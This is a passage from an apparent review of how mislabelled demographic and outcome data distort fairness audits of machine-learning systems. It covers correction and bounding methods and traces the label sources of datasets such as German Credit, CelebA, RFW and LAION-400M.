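The results also depended on the evaluator's arbitrary choice of how probable a race must be before assigning it to someone. Raising this threshold from 50% to 90% increased both the exaggeration and the share of applicants left without a label, which rose from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better, because the smaller error came from two opposing errors that happened to cancel out.

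Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separate the two effects of mislabelling. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and also inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code.

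With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. When race was inferred instead, about 22% of the voters labelled Black were White and 11% of those labelled White were Black. The researchers calculated that these errors would shrink the gap to $1.71 if mislabelled voters were typical of their true groups. But the gap they measured with the inferred labels was $3.42, twice that prediction and larger than the gap with self-reported race.

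This is probably because both the labels and the premiums depend on where people live. A White voter in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labelled "Black", and also has that area's premium. Xin and colleagues found that mislabelling was more common in ZIP codes whose racial composition differed most from the state's, and that mislabelling was still related to premiums after they accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment. The data probably overstates the problem for real insurance, because these premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, while a real customer's premium also depends on things like driving history.

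They also prove that mislabelling must shrink the overall variation between groups if equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction between any two groups and those people are typical. The formula labelled 140,072 Black voters White and only 82,036 White voters Black, although they describe the errors between these two groups as comparatively balanced.

### What an evaluator can infer from the measured figure

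Suppose an evaluator measures the 8.5-point disparity from the first example. If the labels are self-reported, this is probably close to the true disparity. If annotators assigned them, the evaluator can ask some of the people how they describe themselves and use their answers to estimate *a* and *b*. Dividing 8.5 by the multiplier, 0.423, then recovers the true 20 points, provided mislabelling is unrelated to the recogniser's errors. If a formula inferred the labels from addresses, the evaluator knows to check whether the system's decisions also vary by neighbourhood.

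If the source is unknown, the evaluator can't choose between these approaches. The true disparity could be 8.5 points, 20 points, or something else, and the measured figure doesn't even show which group the system treats worse.

Even if the evaluator knew exactly how many people were mislabelled, the true disparity could lie anywhere in a wide range. Suppose the evaluator learns that the 180 people labelled B include 100 members of A and the 920 labelled A include 20 members of B, but not who they are. All 34 errors among the people labelled B could have fallen on members of A, and all the errors among the people labelled A could have fallen on members of A too. Group A would then have 130 errors among 1,000 people and B would have none, a disparity of 13 points in the opposite direction. At the other extreme, the recogniser could have failed on all 20 mislabelled members of B and none of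 the mislabelled members of A. Group B would then have 54 errors among 100 people and A would have 76 among 1,000, a disparity of 46 points. Narrowing this range requires information about which people are mislabelled.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that more than one disparity will fit the data unless the information used to infer people's groups perfectly predicts either the group or the system's results. They show how to calculate the full range of disparities that fit, which is narrow only if the predictions are very good. Awasthi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and add that an evaluator needs data on at least some people for whom the group, the correct answer and the system's decision are all known.

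Even a measured disparity of zero does not rule out a true disparity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a model's output is unrelated to people's inferred groups but still related to their true groups. The paper describes this as already known to researchers in the field, but reports finding no published proof of it.

### When the target labels are wrong

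Target labels can also be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose annotators label 1,000 harmless posts from each of two groups. They label all of group A's posts correctly but mark 100 of group B's as toxic. A toxicity filter trained on these labels flags the same 100 posts.

An evaluator who trusts the labels will find no false positives (harmless posts that the filter flagged), because the filter flagged none of the 1,000 posts labelled harmless in group A or the 900 in group B. The measured disparity is therefore zero. But the filter wrongly flagged 10% of group B's harmless posts and none of group A's, so the true disparity is 10 percentage points.

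A better filter would score worse on this test. Suppose 100 of group B's posts are truly toxic, and a second filter flags exactly those. Annotators labelled 200 of the group's posts toxic, so the evaluator would conclude that the second filter misses half of them. Self-reported demographic labels would not help, because everyone is already in the right group. If the evaluator knew who labelled the posts, they could at least tell whether the same people had labelled the training data.

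*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this problem in COMPAS, whose target labels record new arrests instead of new offences. It cites survey evidence that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The evidence of unequal enforcement is weaker for violent crime.

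They assume, for simplicity, that arrests reveal every Black defendant who reoffended but miss some White defendants who did. They then ask how much the tool's true error rates could differ from the measured ones. Among White defendants, the tool gave a high-risk rating to 23% of those with no new arrest and a low-risk rating to 48% of those with one. Take 1,000 defendants with these rates, 400 of whom were arrested again, and suppose another 120 reoffended without being caught. The effect depends on how the tool had rated those 120:

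| | Measured | If the tool rated all 120 high-risk | If it rated all 120 low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk | 138/600 = 23% | 18/480 = 3.8% | 138/480 = 28.8% |
| People who reoffended but were rated low-risk | 192/400 = 48% | 192/520 = 36.9% | 312/520 = 60% |

Fogliato and colleagues chose 12% as one of their test cases because it would make the true rate of reoffending equal for Black and White defendants. With equal rates, the disparities in the tool's error rates would in most cases be larger than the measured ones, and under some assumptions about missed offences they would change direction. These results count against the argument some people had made that the unequal error rates were merely a consequence of different rates of reoffending.

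Wrong target labels affect some fairness measures more than others. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) consider a lender whose past staff wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. If a model trained on these records accepts the two groups at equal rates, correcting the records won't change that result, because the comparison doesn't use target labels. If the model accepts people recorded as qualified at equal rates in both groups, it also accepts truly qualified people at equal rates, provided the staff's mistakes were random. The people still recorded as qualified are then a fair sample of all qualified people. This would no longer hold if the staff had mostly overlooked a certain kind of qualified applicant. Even with random mistakes, equal acceptance of people recorded as unqualified doesn't imply equal acceptance of truly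 unqualified people, because some of those recorded as unqualified are qualified.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, changed target labels at random in census, credit and online comment data and measured the effects, mostly on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be positive.

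In the first experiment, the model was left unchanged and up to 30% of the labels in the test data were changed. In every dataset, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. In one income prediction task, changing 10% of the labels altered the calibration error by at least 20%. When labels were changed in the training data instead, even 5% made a significant difference for the smallest groups. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels mainly helped the larger group. In a test on images with a 30% minority, calibration for the majority held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, while calibration for the minority worsened even at low rates.

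These experiments show that small groups' results are sensitive to wrong labels, but they don't show how much a disparity would change, because Adebayo and colleagues measured each group separately. A percentage change can also look large if the original error was small. Since the wrong labels were random, the experiments don't cover the more worrying case in which annotators make particular mistakes about one group and the model learns them.

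In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) simulated labelling mistakes against one group. They started with real datasets that showed little discrimination, such as ones with exam grades, lowered the disadvantaged group's scores, and turned the scores into pass or fail labels. They trained models on the altered labels and tested them on both the altered and the original ones. Making a model fairer seemed to make it less accurate when tested on the altered labels, but this trade-off disappeared on the original labels. Calling the trade-off misleading assumes that the original labels were fair, which is easier to accept for a simulation than for a real evaluation. Legast and colleagues also argue that researchers can't draw firm conclusions from popular datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, because nobody knows exactly what biases they contain.

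Evaluators can sometimes detect wrong target labels without a correct set for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for labels that differ from what a model would predict from the rest of the data. The researchers took face pictures with labels marking areas such as hair, and shrank the marked areas for one group. As they altered more of the labels, the estimated error rate for that group rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and then 15.0%, while the other group's stayed near 3%. But the warning signs weakened when they altered all of the group's labels, because a model learns a mistake as the normal pattern if every label for a group is wrong in the same way. The method therefore can't rule out a case like the toxicity example, in which the filter's output matches every label.

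### Weights and group shares

The simplest method for correcting a disparity measured with unreliable demographic labels is to divide it by the multiplier, but this requires estimates of *a* and *b* and assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to the system's errors. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) avoids estimating *a* and *b* by choosing, among several sets of inferred labels, the one whose two groups differ most in their average characteristics. If the same assumption holds, that set has the largest multiplier and so shrinks the disparity least.

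Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. In their first lending example, this method gives the correct disparity of 40 points, because everyone in a neighbourhood has the same chance of a loan regardless of race. In the second, where the lender favours B within each neighbourhood, it gives 18.4 points when the true disparity is 10. If the lender favoured A by 10 points in each neighbourhood, the true disparity would be 30 points and the weighted estimate would be 21.6.

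The method is therefore accurate if people with the same name and address, or whatever else the probabilities are based on, are treated the same regardless of group. This is a serious limitation, because evaluators often want to detect unequal treatment of otherwise similar people. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* that if Black applicants are less likely to get a loan than comparable White applicants, the weighted estimate will always understate the gap. In the mortgage data, the weighted estimate was too low, while the estimates from assigned labels were too high.

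Another approach estimates the size of each group without deciding who belongs to it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) estimates the groups' shares separately among the people a system accepts and the people it rejects. One way is to correct for a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a lender accepts 500 people and rejects 500, and a gender classifier labels 25% of the accepted and 45% of the rejected as women. Earlier tests showed that the classifier recognises 80% of women and mislabels 10% of men as women. If the true share of women among accepted applicants is *w*, then 0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.25, so *w* is 21.4%. The same calculation gives 50% for rejected applicants. The lender has therefore accepted about 107 of 357 women (30%) and 393 of 643 men (61%), a disparity of 31 percentage points. Without the correction,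 the classifier's labels would give a disparity of 22 points.

In experiments with several kinds of difference between the training data and the new data, methods of this type were more accurate than either assigned labels or weights. They also offer some privacy, because a method can estimate a group's share well even if it guesses individuals' gender or race poorly. They still need a dataset with true labels, and the classifier's mistakes on the new applicants must resemble its mistakes on that dataset. An evaluator who doesn't know the source of a gender column can't check this, because they can't run whatever produced the column on people whose gender is known.

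### Bounds and small validated samples

Evaluators who don't know how labels and errors are related can report a range instead of a single figure. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) does this for medical software. Suppose an algorithm misses 200 of 1,000 patients with a disease. According to BISG probabilities, 50 of the missed patients and 150 of the detected ones belong to a certain group, so the weighted estimate of the group's miss rate is 50/200, or 25%. If the true numbers are 60 and 140, the actual rate is 30%. The evaluator can't see the true numbers, but can adjust the 50 and the 150 for various plausible errors and report the lowest and highest miss rates that result. Past tests of the labelling source can help the evaluator decide which errors are plausible, but if the source is unknown, the range is a guess.

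True labels for even a small number of people can narrow the range. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) combine such a sample with probabilities of group membership for everyone else. They calculate the weighted estimate and a second one, which measures how steeply the outcome rises with that probability. The true disparity lies between the two estimates if two differences in how often people have the outcome point in the same direction. One is the difference between actual members of the group and non-members with the same probability. The other is the difference between people with higher and lower probabilities in the same true group. The small sample lets the evaluator check both. In Chen and colleagues' second lending example, the differences point in opposite directions, and both estimates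 are above the true 10 points. In tests on voter records and COMPAS, Elzayn, Black and colleagues' ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

The small sample has to contain enough misplaced people, which is difficult when one group is small. If the evaluator in the face recogniser example contacted 50 people from each labelled group, chance alone would leave *b* uncertain by more than 10 percentage points either way, so the corrected disparity could be anywhere from about 15 to 30 points. The evaluator would also want to know whether the recogniser fails unusually often on misplaced members of B. Only 20 of the 920 people labelled A are misplaced members of B, so a sample of 50 would include about one. Awasthi and colleagues suggest choosing people by how much their answers would improve the estimate, and found that this required considerably fewer true labels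 than other sampling methods.

Similar methods exist for target labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses a small set of patients with known outcomes and a much larger set without them, and fills in the missing outcomes with adjusted predictions. This works only if the known outcomes are correct, so the evaluator has to know where they came from.

### Reducing bias with inferred groups

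Labels that are too unreliable for measuring a disparity may still be useful for reducing it. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six methods for making models fairer when gender or race is inferred. The researchers simulated different levels of inference accuracy on two standard fairness datasets and used real inference models on a third dataset of social media data. When the inferred labels were reasonably accurate, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected model and about as accurate. The method least affected by wrong labels was the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the data so that characteristics such as income have the same distribution in each group.

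This fits Lamy and colleagues' result. If mislabelling only shrinks a disparity, then reducing the measured disparity also reduces the true one, although the developer won't know how much of it remains. The study treated both gender and race as having only two categories, so it doesn't show what would happen to smaller groups. Other evidence counts against relying on inferred labels for this purpose. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* found in simulations that models built to be fair to inferred groups were still unfair to the true groups, to a degree that the method could not remove. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which methods intended to make models fairer made them less fair because the demographic labels were unreliable.

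## Datasets whose labels were traced back to their source

For a few popular datasets, researchers have found out where the labels came from, or at least which parts of the answer are missing, usually years after others had started using the labels in fairness evaluations. These cases show how evaluators come to rely on labels they have misunderstood, but not how often this happens, because researchers tend to investigate datasets that are popular or already look suspicious.

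### German Credit

German Credit describes 1,000 people who took out loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Models trained on it predict who repaid on time, and fairness researchers have often used it to check whether a model treats men and women equally. They assumed that the data records each borrower's sex, which was a natural reading of *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the UCI Machine Learning Repository entry through which most people know the dataset. The entry lists a column for "personal status and sex", and every code for that column applies to only one sex.

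The list was wrong. Grömping (2019) compared it with older German-language sources, and the repository then published a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019).

| Code | Meaning in the 1994 list | Corrected meaning | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man | 50 |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 |
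| 3 | Single man | Married or widowed man | 548 |
| 4 | Married or widowed man | Single woman | 92 |
| 5 | Single woman | (not used) | 0 |

Anyone who followed the 1994 list counted code 2 as women and everyone else as men, so they counted all 92 single women as men and an unknown number of single men as women. No female category in the corrected list includes widows, so their code is uncertain too. Leaving widows aside, the dataset could include between 92 and 402 women.

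An evaluator can't correct for this, because nobody knows what share of the people with code 2 are women, and nobody can ask the borrowers. If the share were half, the multiplier from the previous section would be about 0.37, and a true disparity of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.7. The multiplier also assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group. Here they are all single, and a lending model may well treat single people differently.

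Fabris and colleagues list eight fairness papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected attribute after the correction. The mistake also persists in copies of the data. The description in MaRDI's catalogue entry *German Credit Risk* comes from someone who wrote a short script to make the file readable and dropped columns with obscure descriptions. The resulting file has a "Sex" column with the values "male" and "female". *Modified German Credit data dataset*, from the fairness-checking software package fairmodels, has a similar column and marks it as the protected group. Dua and Graff (2024), in *German credit risk dataset*, also give sex as the sensitive attribute. Users of the original file can look up what code 2 means, but users who see only "male" and "female" have no reason to check.

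### CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph has 40 true-or-false labels, including "Male", "Young" and "Attractive". Users have often treated "Male" as a fact about the person. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024), for example, groups the 40 labels by how much they depend on the observer. It classes "Male" and "Eyeglasses" as objective and "Young" as semi-subjective.

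CelebA's creators wrote very little about the labelling. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) state that "a professional labeling company" did it, but they don't name the company. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), a paper about automated beauty judgements, gives more details from about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, CelebA's first author. According to the emails, the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited from mainland China, and the work took three months.

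The same paper estimates that each annotator made about 50 decisions a minute, which would make careless labelling very likely. This figure seems far too high. The dataset has about 8.1 million labels, or 162,000 per annotator. Someone working eight hours a day for 90 days could finish these by making fewer than four decisions a minute. The estimate of 50 would be right only if annotators labelled every picture about a dozen times.

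We still don't know what instructions the annotators had, how many of them labelled each picture, or what they did with faces they found ambiguous. Some later papers also leave out the few details that have been published. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats the description of the 50 annotators, but Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, mention only the labelling company and write that they do not know how the values were assigned. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, note that the documentation has limited information about who did the labelling. This is a good example of what Fabris and colleagues call sparsity, since part of the answer had been public since 2017.

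Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how CelebA was labelled. They had two annotators independently label 1,000 of its pictures, and the two disagreed about "High Cheekbones" in 512 of them, which is no better than chance. Yet among the 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces they found in CelebA, the dataset's own labels for high cheekbones contradicted each other in only 343, or 7%. There should have been many more contradictions if the original annotators had judged each picture separately and without a shared definition. The published evidence is consistent with one person labelling all the pictures of a celebrity in one sitting, with the company supplying detailed definitions, or with software suggesting the labels.

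CelebA's "Male" label is a fairly accurate record of how people look to others. Wu and colleagues had two people agree on the correct answer for more than 1,000 pictures. By that standard, 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels were wrong. If these mistakes were unrelated to a system's errors, a true disparity of 10 points would appear as 9.6. Wu and colleagues left "Young" out of this check because their annotators had disagreed about it in 169 of 1,000 pictures, so an evaluation that compares age groups in CelebA is less reliable. None of these figures measures how often "Male" matches how the celebrities describe themselves.

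Many fairness evaluations have used the gender label. *Fairness GAN* takes "Male" as the protected attribute and "Attractive" as the decision a model should make fairly. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) also predicts attractiveness and takes its sensitive attribute from CelebA's labels. In these studies the same pool of annotators supplied both the group labels and the attractiveness labels. That could be a problem if one feature of a picture affected both judgements. Park and He found that the labels for lipstick and heavy make-up were strongly associated with not being labelled male. An annotator who relied on make-up might label a woman without any as both male and unattractive, and an evaluator would then count her unfavourable label as a man's.

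### Racial Faces in the Wild and BUPT

Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) is a test set for face recognition with four groups of equal size, called Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. BUPT-Balancedface and BUPT-Globalface are related training sets with the same four groups. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) describes the labels in all three datasets as based on skin tone, and *Massively Annotated Datasets for Assessment of Synthetic and Real Data* (2024) calls the BUPT labels "skin tone-based". A reader who accepts this would take a difference in error rates between the groups as evidence about skin colour.

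The papers that introduced the datasets give a different account. For *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues took pictures from an existing celebrity collection. They chose Asian and Indian people by the nationality listed in Freebase, and Caucasian and African people by the race that Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, estimated from their pictures. They kept a person only if Face++ assigned most of that person's pictures to the same race, and they checked some low-confidence pictures by hand. The BUPT datasets also combine Freebase nationalities with Face++ estimates, according to *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The celebrity collection had too few Asian and Indian people, so the researchers downloaded pictures of more from Google, again choosing them by nationality.

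The four groups therefore rest on two different ideas of race. Two contain people of certain nationalities, and the other two contain people whom a program classified as having a certain appearance. An American actor of Indian descent could be missing from the Indian group because of nationality and from the other groups because of appearance.

Using a face-analysis program to define the groups also makes the test partly circular. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested Face++ itself on RFW, along with three other commercial services. Face++ correctly identified whether both pictures showed the same person in 93.9% of difficult pairs for the Caucasian group and 87.5% for the African group. The correct answers came from the names in the celebrity collection, not from Face++, but Face++ had been used to help select the people in the test.

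The dataset excludes people whose race Face++ estimated inconsistently, and their faces may also be harder to recognise. Suppose a recogniser is tested on 1,000 Black people. It fails on 8% of the 800 whom Face++ classifies consistently and on 24% of the other 200, so its overall error rate is 11.2%. Among 1,000 White people, it fails on 5% of the 900 whom Face++ classifies consistently and on 15% of the other 100, or 6% overall. The true disparity is 5.2 percentage points, but a test with only the consistently classified people would show 3. This can happen even if a different company made the recogniser, as long as it also has difficulty with the pictures that Face++ classifies inconsistently.

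Circularity doesn't explain all the results. Face++ was the most accurate of the four services on all four groups, including the two chosen by nationality. The other companies' services also showed gaps between groups, and their average accuracy was lower for the African group too.

Wang, Deng and colleagues also used Face++ to measure the age, gender and head pose of the people in each group, and concluded that the groups were similar enough for a fair comparison. This use is harder to defend, because if Face++ misjudged ages more often in one group, they could have missed a real difference between the groups.

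Researchers still use these datasets together. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains models on BUPT-Balancedface and tests them on RFW. It reports correcting the entries for a few people in RFW who were listed under more than one ethnicity. The groups in both datasets come from the same kind of process, so a method could learn to be fair to groups as nationality records and Face++ define them, and the test would not show whether it is fair to people grouped differently. The paper reduces this risk by also testing on two other datasets.

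### Two datasets with openly inferred labels

Newer datasets often have too many pictures for people to label, so their creators use models instead. In two recent cases, the creators explain how they did this. Readers therefore know where the labels came from, but they also need to know what the creators checked them against.

LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which developers have used to train image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) added labels for perceived gender and race or ethnicity to almost 200 million people detected in the pictures. For gender, they had three models label a sample of 3 million detected people. They selected 100,000 cases, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to label the full dataset. They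 built the race classifier in a similar way, starting from pictures whose captions contained words associated with each group.

The gender classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out examples from the selected cases. This figure measures agreement with the three models, mostly on pictures where they agreed with one another, so it probably overstates accuracy on harder pictures. The classifier was 95% and 90% accurate on two other datasets.

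The researchers also had two people label 648 pictures. For race, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier was therefore about as good a judge of perceived race as a second person, but the two people often disagreed. For gender, there was no confusion between male and female, though the classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of a person was hidden.

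No one asked the people in the pictures how they describe themselves. That is reasonable for this study, because Girrbach and colleagues wanted to know how the training pictures shape a model's gender bias, and a model can learn only from what the pictures and captions contain. They found that how often each gender appears with certain words in the dataset accounts for 60–70% of the gender bias in the models CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The same labels would be a poor basis for estimating how many Hispanic people the dataset includes.

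Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) built *AI-Face*, a dataset of about 1.2 million generated faces and 400,000 real ones, to test programs that detect artificially generated faces. To label the faces, they trained one classifier for gender and another for age on IMDB-WIKI, and used a colour-matching method for skin tone. They decided against existing tools such as Face++, partly because the tools might introduce bias of their own. They then compared 12 detectors across the resulting groups.

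Three people judged a sample of pictures to check the labels, and their majority answer counted as correct. In one test, the researchers chose 1,000 pictures whose labels in AI-Face differed from those in two older datasets. AI-Face's gender labels were almost 79 percentage points more accurate than those of one older dataset. Choosing only disagreements inflates the gap, because with only two gender labels, one dataset must be wrong whenever the other is right. The test is good evidence that AI-Face's labels are better in disputed cases, but it doesn't show how accurate they are overall.

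The paper defines gender by sex at birth, which a wholly generated face does not have. Gender labels for such faces can only be checked against viewers' judgement, so "perceived gender" would be more accurate. Lin and colleagues also treat IMDB-WIKI's labels as true, but the labels come from online profiles and we don't know who filled in those profiles, so even a dataset with a well-documented source can depend on an earlier one whose source is partly unknown.

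### Did a person label the data at all?

Documentation that credits human annotators may also be wrong, because annotators can use a language model without telling anyone. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West first measured this in 2023. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts, looked for signs of pasted or machine-written text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment, their estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when they asked workers not to use a model and made copying harder.

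These figures are a poor guide to how many of today's labels come from models, because they are old and come from writing tasks. A language model saves a lot of effort when the job is to write a summary, but much less when it is to tick "toxic" or "not toxic". But models have improved a great deal since 2023 and can now label pictures as well as text. The methods from 2023 would also mostly miss workers who copy a model's answer by ticking a box, because a tick leaves no text to analyse.

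Annotators' hidden use of models would be especially hard to notice because it can make labels look more reliable. If three annotators each ask the same chatbot whether a comment is toxic, they will usually give the same answer, and the dataset's creators will report high agreement. A toxicity filter built on that chatbot would also score well on the dataset, because its mistakes would match those in the labels. The human checks on LAION-400M and AI-Face would likewise lose their value if the checkers had relied on a model.

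## Why the source goes unrecorded, and what templates and rules have changed

CelebA's documentation left out details about its annotators. The few that are known became public because another team emailed one of the dataset's creators.

Researchers who study annotation suggest several reasons for such omissions. A dataset may lack self-reported labels because its creators could not contact the people in the photographs, and a paper may leave out annotators' ages to protect them. Neither reason explains why a paper doesn't state the type of source, which takes only a few words, such as "labelled by paid students" or "taken from patient records".

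### People nobody can ask

Many image datasets come from automatic web searches, and their creators never contact the people in the pictures. Contact is especially difficult for Google Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3.3 million captioned web images, because its creators replaced names in the captions with general terms. For example, they replaced "Harrison Ford" with "actor". Anyone who wanted to ask these people about their gender or ethnicity would first have to identify them.

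Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label the age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity of people in 18,889 of this dataset's pictures to find out which groups appear in it. Three workers judged each person from a cropped image, so that the surroundings would not influence them. The researchers told the workers and future users that the labels record how people look to others, and put "perceived" in the label set's name.

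Scraping therefore ruled out self-reports, but the team could still name its source. Other teams that scraped their data could have done the same. Many did not, and a more likely reason than scraping is the one Scheuerman and colleagues give for face databases, that the creators thought gender and race were too obvious to need a description.

### Companies and platforms in between

When researchers buy labels through a company or platform, they may know little about the annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on crowdwork and argues that platforms treat workers as interchangeable. Researchers often choose workers by measures of quality rather than by background or experience. Even a reader who knows which platform was used learns little about the workers, because their demographics vary by country. In research that the paper cites, over 60% of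 US crowdworkers were women, while most crowdworkers in most other countries were men.

This distance also affects the labels. Workers often assume that the researchers know better, since the researchers supplied the data and the categories. If the instructions are unclear, many workers guess what the researchers would answer. Their labels then mix their own judgement with a guess about the researchers' judgement, and readers can't tell this from a paper that names "crowdworkers" as its source.

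Confidentiality may be another obstacle. According to Díaz and colleagues, online content moderators often have to sign agreements that stop them from discussing what they see, even to get support. But these agreements bind the workers and wouldn't stop a researcher from writing that a company's staff had labelled the data, as CelebA's creators did. Further detail depends on what the company is willing to share, and a researcher has most influence over that before paying. The review is good evidence that researchers and annotators are far apart, but it doesn't show how often companies have refused to describe their annotators.

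### Inherited and merged datasets

A team that reuses someone else's data may be unable to find out who labelled it. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) allows for this. It adapts the questionnaire from *Datasheets for Datasets* for machine translation, where the person filling in the form is often an expert who did not create the dataset. It leaves out every question about preprocessing, cleaning and labelling because the expert "will, most likely, not know anything on this topic", though the expert can still add whatever information is available.

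Removing the labelling question makes the gap harder to see, though it is sensible not to demand answers that people don't have. Readers of the adapted form see a complete set of answers with nothing about labelling, whereas the original form would have shown them the question with "unknown" written under it.

Merging adds to the problem, because several teams may have labelled the same item. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, traced datasets of harmful content in Hausa, Swahili and French back to their origins. For the Swahili part of AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset, the AfriHate team relabelled tweets from three earlier collections, one about sentiment, one about election misinformation and one about hate speech in Kenya. Another team merged tweets from the same three collections into a set of 101,014 items about political hate speech.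 A tweet could therefore have a sentiment label from one team and hate-speech labels from two or three others.

Descriptions can also be applied to the wrong data. One of the datasets in this audit has a reputation for being written by experts, but the experts wrote only the original English material, and the Hausa and Swahili versions are machine translations. Onuoha and colleagues at first made this kind of mistake with two datasets. They relied on other people's descriptions, which implied that native speakers had written the items, and learned that the items were translations only when they read the original papers. In these cases the creators had published the source, but later descriptions left it out.

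### Little credit for describing labels

The audit of NLP papers found that authors describe annotators less fully when they collect ratings of a model's output than when they build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that such ratings became much more common after 2022.

Full documentation also takes a lot of work. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that when they documented a diabetes dataset, one standard form took more than 15 people over two months to complete. They know of no career or funding rewards for this work, and they note that most guidance is voluntary. These are plausible reasons for not completing a form with dozens of questions, but they don't explain why a paper lacks even one sentence about who did the labelling. That sentence takes almost no effort to write while the labelling is under way, but it is much harder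 to write later, when the annotators have left and nobody kept notes.

Authors tend to supply what journals request. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a language model to examine 4,041 dataset papers from the journals *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. The items authors reported most often were ones the journals' instructions mention, such as what the data could be used for. Among papers whose data people had labelled, 97% described the labelling process but under 4% described the annotators.

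### Privacy and welfare

The best reasons for leaving out information about annotators concern their safety. Suppose a paper about hate speech in Hausa gives the age, gender, home town and political views of each of its three annotators. Their colleagues could probably identify them, and so might the people whose posts they labelled as hateful. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers to report more about annotators, but they also warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details when doing so would be unsafe or unnecessary.

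Concern for annotators' welfare can justify gaps in other information. Reading abuse for weeks is harmful, so some dataset creators avoid having several people label the same item, which means they can't calculate agreement between annotators. Onuoha and colleagues found at least one dataset with no agreement figure for this reason and do not treat it as negligence. They point out that, unfairly, languages with the fewest available annotators end up with the least-checked labels.

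Dataset creators can protect annotators and still name the type of source. In most cases, writing "Three paid native speakers labelled the posts, one speaker per post" would endanger nobody, and it would also explain why there is no agreement figure. If "native speakers from Kano" is too revealing, creators can write "annotators", and readers will still know that the labels did not come from self-reports, records or models.

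Creators can often publish more than this about their labellers if they leave out names. Garcia and colleagues surveyed their workers and released the anonymised answers with the labels. Of the 84 workers who responded, 74% were from the United States and 20% from India, and only 14% described their own skin as one of the three darker types on a six-point scale. These details help readers interpret the workers' moderate agreement on ethnicity, which the researchers suggest may be partly due to their similar backgrounds. Age and nationality are less likely to identify a worker among 84 people than in a team of three, though the few workers who were the only ones from their country are easier to identify.

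The survey let workers describe themselves as non-binary, although none did. When labelling the people in the pictures, the same workers could choose only "man", "woman" or "unsure". Because Garcia and colleagues published both lists of options, readers can see that the workers could not have labelled anyone in the pictures as non-binary.

### What the templates ask about labels

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing datasets. The table shows the parts of five of these forms that relate most directly to the labelling source.

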